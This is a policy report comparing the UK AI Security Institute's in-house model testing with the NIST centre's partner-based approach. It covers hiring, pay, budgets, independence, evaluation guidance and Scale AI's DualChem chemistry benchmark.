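# In-house AI testing at the UK AI Security Institute compared with NIST's convening model

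## What are the two bodies, and what would count as independent evaluation capacity?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models. Both began in late 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, built to do its testing in-house. CAISSI is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that works largely by convening. Its staff bring companies, academics and other agencies together to agree on methods and guidance, and leave much of the testing to them. The American body has changed its name twice in three years, but "the NIST centre" describes it under all three names.

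The contrast is one of degree. AISI also pays outside researchers, and the NIST centre also runs tests of its own.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models are hard to test because they don't have a single intended use to test against, as a bridge or a drug does. The same model may write software, tutor a child and answer questions about toxic chemicals, and its developer finds out how well it does each mostly by trying it.

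An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

In July 2026 the two bodies jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests they used was ExploitBench, a benchmark (a standardised set of tasks that testers can put to any model). Each task gives the model a software vulnerability, and the model has to produce an exploit (working attack code) from start to finish. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) plots the success rates of Kimi K3 and other models with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals matter because a model that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, so a small gap between two models may be noise.

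Other evaluations measure "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. One way to measure it is to give the same task to people with the model and people without it, which is slow and expensive. The rules for doing this well are still under discussion. On 24 November 2026, the NIST centre asked for public comment on a draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

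Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps without fresh instructions, are even harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight. But an agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by going through every step. So a good evaluation needs both a score and people with the skill and time to read what the model did.

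### Why a government might want its own tests

Developers already run evaluations, and they know their own models better than any outsider. A second set of government tests could look like waste.

A company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it has an incentive to favor it when deciding which tests to run and which results to publish. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where officials at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards. An important difference is that officials can buy a car from a dealer but need the developer's permission to access an unreleased AI model, which is stored on the developer's servers.

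Governments also know things that companies don't, because much of the information about nerve agents and foreign states' hacking tools is classified. Without that information, it is hard to write good tests for these dangers. When Scale AI agreed to build tests with the NIST centre, the officials picked chemistry as the first subject. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company brought skill in building evaluations and the government brought knowledge of the risks.

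Fenkell also gave a more technical reason. Models memorise widely circulated tests, and their scores then overstate what they can do. A government that keeps its own questions secret can trust the results more. The problem is real, though Fenkell has an interest in the conclusion because his company builds such tests for government customers.

Some developers have no reason to help evaluators. The NIST centre's mandate includes searching for backdoors and other covert behaviour in systems from rival countries, and a developer that built a backdoor can't be expected to report it. Governments also have to plan for emergencies. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how the state should respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Officials probably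 couldn't do that from company summaries alone.

Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked, in the Associated Press report, what government testing is for if the largest companies are also building internal evaluation teams and hiring outside firms. One answer, from the same report, is that the companies can limit what those firms see and can stop using them. This is a good argument against relying on hired evaluators, but it favours a government body only if the companies have less power over that body.

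### The British body

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November 2023, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It tests models before and after release, studies remedies such as better safeguards, and funds outside researchers.

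Until the summer of 2026, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is a unit with no legal existence apart from its ministry, and its staff answer through their directors to a minister. Parliament has not passed a law that sets out AISI's duties or protects its leadership.

On 22 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet. The AI Security Institute's website still placed it in DSIT in October, but by then the Cabinet Office was issuing press releases jointly with it. The July announcement contained no new powers for AISI and no separate legal status. (It did create an "AI Taskforce" to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Despite the name,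 this is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023.)

The move could increase or reduce AISI's freedom. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that critics fear the end of a dedicated technology department will weaken the institutional focus on AI safety. But AISI now sits closer to the Prime Minister, which may help it get attention and money but may also attract more political interest in its findings.

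### The American body

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce whose traditional work is measurement. Its staff calibrate instruments, supply reference materials of known composition, provide official time and maintain standards for weights and measures. They also write technical guidance, which companies mostly adopt by choice. NIST isn't a regulator and has no general power to license AI models or keep them off the market.

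The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The Department of Commerce confirmed that the centre would stay within NIST.

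By late October 2026, CAISI had taken its third name, CAISSI, because of a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as the same technologies that the existing legal definition of AI covers. So a federal document on "SI systems" in late 2026 is about ordinary AI systems, and the term doesn't imply that they surpass people.

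The 2026 renaming barely changed the centre's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost line for line, with "AI" changed to "SI". The centre is to help write guidelines and voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American and foreign systems, and develops evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also has to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

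It is odd for a testing body to help defend the AI industry from foreign rules. The centre is also supposed to find out whether American models are dangerous and to serve as the industry's contact in government. These roles don't prove that its tests are lenient, but they give it two kinds of client, government and industry, while AISI's stated mission is to serve governments. The difference shouldn't be overstated, since AISI also works closely with AI companies on the safety of their products.

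The centre is part of NIST, and in November 2026 the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. The Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which is misleading if "independent" means separate from NIST.

### Neither body can demand a model

Neither AISI nor the NIST centre can compel a company to submit a model for testing. The NIST centre relies on voluntary agreements, as its mandate states. AISI relies on collaboration with developers, who give it permission to test models before their public release (pre-deployment access).

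British ministers have so far used persuasion. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." At the same time, the Cabinet Office said the government would explore stronger legal protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The ideas it described concern essential services and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and don't include a duty to hand over models for testing.

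Permission matters much less for open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so a government team can download the model and run whatever tests it likes. The NIST centre has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The need for permission is a problem for testing closed models, which include many of the most capable ones, especially in the weeks before release, when a finding could still change what the developer does.

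### Judging capacity and independence

Evaluation capacity is the staff, money, tools and model access with which a body can run its own tests. A fifth measure, the tests a body has completed, shows whether it can put those resources to use. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, but budgets alone would be a poor guide to capacity, because a well-funded team without access to new models can test only old ones, and a small team may borrow specialists and computers from other agencies.

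Scale AI worked with the NIST centre to build DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark, and the company has run it on about 30 frontier models. The American government now knows more about those models. But the centre itself has gained capacity, rather than borrowed it, only if its own staff could run the benchmark on the next model and interpret the results without Scale.

Independence is the freedom to choose tests, run them and report the results without the consent of the developer or of a political superior. It comes down to four questions:

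1. Who chooses the tests? A developer that can rule out a line of questioning can hide a weakness without falsifying anything.
2. Who runs them? A body that only reads a developer's results has to trust the set-up, including which version of the model the developer used.
3. Who grants access, and can they take it away? An evaluator who fears losing the next model has a reason to go easy on this one.
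4. Who decides on publication? This applies to unwelcome test results in particular. An agency can go on publishing guidance while it holds back its findings about named models.

Early access to a model adds to an evaluator's capacity while it lasts, but the developer's power to end that access reduces the evaluator's independence. Needing a political superior's consent is separate from needing a developer's, because a ministry may protect its testers from companies and still suppress a report that embarrasses the government.

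Some limits on publication are reasonable. A report containing a working cyberattack or the missing steps in a recipe for a chemical weapon would do harm, and a careful evaluator would leave those details out regardless of who was in charge. A body's ability to publish its overall conclusion against the wishes of someone powerful is a better sign of independence than whether it publishes every detail.

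Capacity and independence can also conflict. A developer may offer earlier or deeper access in return for confidentiality. The Associated Press reports concern that closer ties between the NIST centre and the White House could lead to altered or muted findings, but also the view that these ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

An evaluator can have a lot of capacity and little independence, or the reverse. Suppose one country has an institute with 200 engineers, its own computing cluster and a copy of every major model a month before release, but its contracts let developers strike tests off the list, and a minister approves each report. A neighbouring country has an office of four people who download open-weight models, test them as they see fit and publish the results without asking anyone. If the institute reports that a new model is safe, an outsider can't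 tell whether the engineers found nothing or weren't allowed to look. The office's reports are frank, but it can't test a closed model until the developer gives it access.

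## How does the UK institute recruit, pay and fund its technical staff?

AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them in technical roles, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job notice from mid-2026. DSIT (2026) also counted more than 100 technical staff in its annual report and accounts for the year to March. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in May 2026, gives a lower figure of "roughly 100 employees", which probably leaves out policy and operations staff.

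AISI hires and pays many of its technical staff under special rules, but it has advertised senior operations jobs on ordinary civil service terms.

### A start-up inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". The comparison fits its research teams best. In October 2026, its job board grouped several of them under "Risks" and "Solutions". "Risks" covered a cyber and autonomous systems team and a chemical and biological team. "Solutions" covered an alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend, and a Red Team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weak points. Separate teams work on human influence and on core technology.

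The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Misuse Red Team*, a notice for posts that closed in September 2026, that its research scientists typically choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. If practice matches the notice, the people who choose the tests also understand them. Research engineers build the software that runs the experiments at scale. Two researchers lead the misuse team, and one of them, Xander Davies, was 25 when the New York Times visited.

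Many of AISI's senior researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. In mid-2026, Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was its chief technology officer. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI's Director, who runs policy, national security and operations, shares the leadership equally with a Chief Research Officer, who runs the science.

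AISI can publish quickly. In April 2026 it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. Having its own engineers helps, because a team that writes its own testing software can change it without waiting for a contractor. AISI's main tool is Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. In June 2026 AISI began to release more of the software behind its tests.

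The start-up comparison has limits. The AI Security Institute's *Head of Business Operations*, an undated job notice from AISI's time in DSIT, required applicants to write a personal statement of up to 750 words, meet civil service nationality rules and spend 40–60% of their time in the office. The duties included finding the "friction points" that slow AISI's teams down.

### Hiring without open competition

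British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the appointment is part of a government employment programme. Civil servants call this an appointment by exception.

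The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* sets out ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments (loans of staff from another employer) and posts that need highly specialist skills. In most cases a department can make a temporary appointment by itself, and the Commission audits it later. But the Commission must approve in advance every exception at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, normally a director's grade. It must also approve anyone appointed by exception at a lower grade whose salary reaches the minimum for that band.

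The salary test probably applied to many of AISI's hires. Its experienced research engineers don't run directorates, but AISI pays them far more than the usual salary for their civil service grade. Under the normal procedure, the Commission would have had to approve each of these appointments separately.

AISI took its recruitment problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work fast and couldn't find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government. It also said that candidates were used to companies where new hires start about a week after applying.

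The Commission responded by giving AISI a "class approval", which lets a department make several appointments by exception under fixed conditions, before it has chosen the individuals and without seeking approval for each one. AISI's conditions covered the type of role and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments, monitored how AISI used them, and raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved. It has since given class approvals to other organisations.

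AISI's selection process is still fairly demanding. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and sit two to four interviews, according to AISI's careers page. AISI also advertises technical posts publicly, so appointments by exception don't necessarily go to officials' personal contacts. The Commission's account describes faster hiring but gives no average time, so it is less clear whether AISI now matches the companies' one-week pace.

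AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, which it can't do for most other staff. But it strongly prefers red-team candidates who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, a form of security vetting that usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists the names of people whom departments appoint under those approvals. The list for April to September 2025 has 15 AISI entries, six of them with notification dates in late October. The appointees include heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. All 15 have 24-month temporary appointments. Every other entry on the list, from school advisers to competition lawyers, is a secondment.

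The list leaves out people below the pay threshold, people whose names the government withholds, and people who accepted a job but never started. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gives some older figures for the lower grades. The department counted 16 appointments by exception in July and August 2024, 15 of them below the senior civil service, and said many of its recent ones were technical staff for AISI.

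Appointments by exception had become controversial across government that summer, and the Commission reviewed those that departments had made without its prior approval. It was largely satisfied but told departments to keep better records and challenge requests more firmly. By its follow-up in December 2025, only about half of the organisations had carried out all its recommendations.

### Does AISI pay industry salaries?

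It doesn't, although it pays far more than the civil service normally would. AISI splits a technical salary into a base and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary only. These are the levels in the September 2026 notice, with the pension contribution worked out from that rate:

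| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

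The allowance makes up about two-fifths to half of the salary at every level. Without it, AISI's most senior researchers would earn about as much as a senior manager in its operations team. AISI advertised its Head of Business Operations post at £67,250 to £79,440 with no allowance, and new entrants normally start at the bottom of that range. AISI also keeps these research posts outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deeper expertise in frontier AI.

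A research engineer hired at the bottom of AISI's Level 6 would earn £125,000 a year, or about £146,600 with the employer's pension contribution. That is almost 70% more than the package for the Head of Business Operations, who starts on £67,250 and gets about £86,700 with a pension contribution of £19,482. The engineer's pay includes an allowance on which AISI makes no pension contributions. If it did, she would get another £14,600 a year.

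Suppose she also has an offer from an AI company. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had walked away from "multimillion-dollar" packages. The smallest sum that fits that description is $2 million. If we cautiously assume that the company would spread it over four years, she would get $500,000 a year. AISI's £125,000 was worth about $168,000 at the newspaper's exchange rate, or about a third as much. If the company paid the $2 million in a single year, AISI's offer would be about a twelfth as much.

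Many of AISI's recruits won't have had a multimillion-dollar offer, but the pay gap extends beyond the most sought-after researchers. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, describes the top of the American federal pay scale, around $250,000, as a fraction of what companies pay even median AI talent. The think tank is arguing for changes to federal hiring, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, AISI's ceiling of £145,000, about $195,000, is lower than the American one.

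AISI's technical salaries aren't the highest in government. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office advertised for a director to promote the use of AI across departments, at up to £163,000, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). That is £18,000 above AISI's Level 7 ceiling, though AISI's senior leaders can also earn more than that ceiling.

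Total salaries for Levels 5 to 7 were the same in September 2026 as in JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team*, a copy of a notice from around April 2025. At Levels 6 and 7, AISI has raised the base salary by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. The change gives a new recruit about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions but no extra pay.

### Why people take the job

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. AISI's recruitment material advertises access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and work alongside national security specialists. Few employers can offer that combination, and an AI company would have trouble giving its staff early access to its competitors' models.

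AISI also promises research without product pressure, chances to publish, and early responsibility for important problems. These are advertisements, so they are better evidence of what AISI thinks will attract people than of what the job is like. Still, some evidence suggests the appeal is real. Davies joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and some of his colleagues described working there as a "tour of duty".

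The phrase suggests that a short contract may make the pay easier to accept. Giving up a company salary for two years is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up for a career, particularly if the experience helps someone get a better job afterwards. The lower pay also means AISI selects for people who care a lot about AI risk or can afford a pay cut, which probably narrows the range of people it hires.

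### Budget, grants and computing

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In 2023, before AISI existed, ministers committed £100 million to the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. In May 2026, the New York Times reported total government backing of £360 million. These sums probably overlap, so adding them together would probably overstate the total. The £240 million alone would cover a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year.

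On 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, the government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for that sum, so a new yearly budget can't be calculated from it. At the existing rate, it equals almost two years of funding. The package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate project from the one funded by the £100 million of 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

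Salaries take up less of AISI's budget than one might expect. If AISI paid 100 technical staff the Level 7 rate, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year, before employer's taxes. That is a quarter of £66 million, and most of them earn less than Level 7. AISI could probably afford to raise its pay ceiling, so the limit seems to owe more to what the government is willing to pay a civil servant than to a shortage of money. (For scale, the NIST centre's whole budget is about $10 million a year.)

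Some of the money associated with AISI goes to outside researchers, whose work AISI can use but who don't add to the staff testing new models. The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) described it as a funding consortium that would distribute up to £27 million, so AISI isn't the only contributor. The project had made awards to more than 60 teams by mid-2026. AISI also launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 a project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's website gives a different total, over £15 million in grants.

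Computing is funded separately. AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme, a set of national supercomputing investments worth more than £1.5 billion in total, which it shares with other researchers. The Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. This access lets AISI run large experiments on open-weight models without renting all its machines from a technology company. It doesn't help with closed models, which run on computers that the developer controls.

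### Short contracts and turnover

The 24-month appointments let AISI hire quickly, but they also make it harder to retain knowledge. The terms of the people the Commission listed in April 2025 will end around spring 2027 unless AISI extends them. At their pay level, the Commission must approve each extension of an appointment it previously agreed. A separate exception allows some temporary staff to become permanent. Evaluation depends heavily on experience, and written records won't fully capture a departing tester's sense of where earlier models went wrong.

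AISI has lost much of the senior team that built its research programme. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in September 2025. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by the time they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, AISI's careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist. These changes don't show how quickly ordinary researchers leave.

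DSIT was broken up during this period. In the House of Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that a reorganisation takes about 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", and asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum. Computer Weekly reported the exchange in July 2026.

### Ties to the companies

AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and members of its misuse team may work with outside teams from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's researchers aren't told how the top models are trained, the New York Times reported, so someone who has built such models can better guess where to look for faults. Former employees also know whom to call when a test finds something serious.

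The same ties create conflicts of interest. A researcher may be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues. Someone on a two-year contract has to think about the next job, and the companies that AISI tests are among the most obvious employers. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that its staff don't simply go easy on their friends. Their ties could still have subtler effects, such as a researcher choosing gentler wording or deciding not to pursue a promising attack.

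The best-known safeguard concerns AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after he joined the government. The sale removed a direct financial interest in one of the companies that AISI tests most closely. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 reports suggested it could soon be worth $900 billion.

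For other staff, the public safeguards are more general. The Civil Service Code sets standards of behaviour for all civil servants, and the Director is responsible for AISI's arrangements on ethics and risk. Temporary appointments are a better safeguard than secondments, because a secondee normally still has a job with the employer that lent them. AISI takes some secondees, although none of the 15 people on the Commission's list is one. The published list shows who has joined AISI at a high salary, but not their previous employers, any shares they hold or where they go when they leave.

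## How does NIST's convening model work, and what has it produced?

NIST gets much of its expertise from people employed elsewhere, whereas AISI mainly hires experts into government. NIST staff invite outside organisations to advise on methods, comment on drafts, build tests and submit systems for testing. These organisations mostly cover their own costs.

### The consortium

The largest of these arrangements began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), offered members a "convening space" to share knowledge and do joint research. Any organisation with expertise, data, products or models to contribute could apply, and NIST promised to select applicants on a first-come, first-served basis.

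Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and premises, but American law doesn't let it pay the partner. A CRADA is therefore a cheap way for a small agency to get help, but it favours partners that can afford unpaid work or expect to gain something from it.

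Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's creation on 8 February 2024, according to NIST. It started with more than 200 members and had 280 by December, according to BABL AI, a member that audits AI systems. Members included developers of frontier models, such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as universities, civil society groups and MLCommons, a non-profit that builds benchmarks. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, was not a member.

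NIST based the consortium's first agenda on a workshop held on 17 November 2023. The law firm Husch Blackwell lists the five resulting working groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The founding notice had set them ambitious goals, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments and methods for red-teaming.

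It is hard to tell how far the groups got. Members first met in person in December 2024 to review the year and discuss priorities for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST hadn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST issued guidance in 2024 on several of the groups' subjects, and members may have shaped it, but outsiders can't see who contributed what.

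On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025. In NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, officials expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that the work had slowed or stopped. They planned six task groups:

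- One group writes "zero drafts", which are early but thorough versions of testing standards. NIST passes them to the private organisations that write formal standards.
- A second group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- A third develops tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in a NIST research programme called ARIA.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It aims to make language models more reliable for intelligence analysis.
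- Another group designs standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares methods for measuring AI capabilities in those fields.

The chemical and biological group comes closest to AISI's work on dangerous capabilities, but its job is to share approaches. According to the agreement that members sign, NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

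### Voluntary guidance

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than the centre. It sorts the work of managing AI risks into four functions. An organisation *governs* by deciding who is responsible for what, *maps* where it will use a system and what could go wrong, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them by acting on what it finds. The framework is voluntary, and general enough to cover a recruitment tool or a frontier model.

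NIST has since moved towards more specific advice on generative AI, misuse and evaluation:

| Document | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risks in any organisation | Final text, January 2023 |
| Generative AI profile | Applying the framework to generative AI | Draft, April 2024; final text, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful general-purpose models | Drafts, July 2024 and January 2025 |
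| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment | Early 2026 |
| Uplift guidance | Measuring how much a model helps its users | Draft, November 2026 |

The guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, take a "marginal risk" approach, in which evaluators ask what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. A model that repeats a poison recipe available in a library adds little, but one that explains why a poisoner's last batch failed may add a lot. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a similar approach, so the idea has spread beyond the companies NIST was addressing.

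AI 800-2 deals with the more basic problem of running a benchmark properly. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result before choosing a test. NIST recommends automated benchmarks for stable tasks whose answers a computer can check. They work less well when the task is subjective or changes over time, or when a person works alongside the model.

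In AI 800-3, NIST separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and would give the same answers every time, has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70%. If the test writers chose those questions at random, its generalised accuracy (its accuracy across all the questions they could have picked) has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Running the same test again won't shrink that margin, and another model that scores 75% may be no better at the subject.

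NIST suggests analysing such results with generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for differences between questions. A simple version looks like this, where *p* is the probability that a given AI model answers a given question correctly:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

Evaluators can estimate the abilities and difficulties together by fitting the equation to many results at once. They also learn about the benchmark itself, such as whether a few very hard questions account for most of the failures. These models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

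This work is useful to testers in any country. It improves the quality of evaluations without adding people to run them.

### How long a document takes

Guidance moves slowly through NIST's process. According to a timeline from NIST (2024), the Risk Management Framework took 13 months to go from a concept paper in December 2021 to version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST released full drafts in March and August 2022 and took public comments on each.

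Generative AI became a mass-market product when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The last comment period on NIST's framework had already closed and publication was two months away, so NIST had to write a supplement. It set up a public working group in June 2023, requested information from the public from that December until February 2024, and published a draft profile in April. By the time NIST published the final text in July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had also released GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

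Models now come out faster. The centre assessed three new Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, between April and July 2026. At that rate, about ten would come out in the 13 months the framework took, counting only the Chinese models the centre chose to assess.

The delay is less serious than it looks from these figures, because good advice on method can remain useful through many generations of models. For example, an evaluator should state what a test measures regardless of whether the model dates from 2022 or 2026. Companies and researchers can also use drafts before they are final. NIST counted AI 800-1 among five products it had "successfully delivered" under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although the centre's NIST news list includes announcements of two drafts and no final version. The slow process is a bigger problem when a new capability makes the method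 obsolete. AI 800-2, for example, covers automated benchmarks, which are poorly suited to testing an agent that works with people in a changing environment.

### DualChem and the use of partners

NIST also works with individual partners. The most developed example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on 28 October 2026. It was the first benchmark from a CRADA that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025.

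DualChem tests how models handle "dual-use" questions, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Older chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. Most models can learn to refuse someone who asks for a nerve agent by name, but a question about a synthesis step might come from a drug researcher or from someone who wants to poison people. The 600 questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated them, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them.

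The centre chose the subject, and its staff worked with Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag. Scale ran the roughly 30 models itself.

The models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to Scale's figures in FedScoop. If we treat the test's 600 questions as a random sample, the choice of questions alone gives the top score a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The gap between the best models and the typical one is much larger than this margin.

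The results on safeguards are more worrying. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was, and they usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Developers could conclude that teaching a model to spot dangerous questions isn't enough to make it refuse them.

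DualChem gives the government a held-out test in a field where it has particular knowledge, and the centre didn't have to hire a team of chemists to write it. But the partnership took 20 months to publish its first benchmark. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy head, says the company could "easily" build more in other fields, so later benchmarks may come faster.

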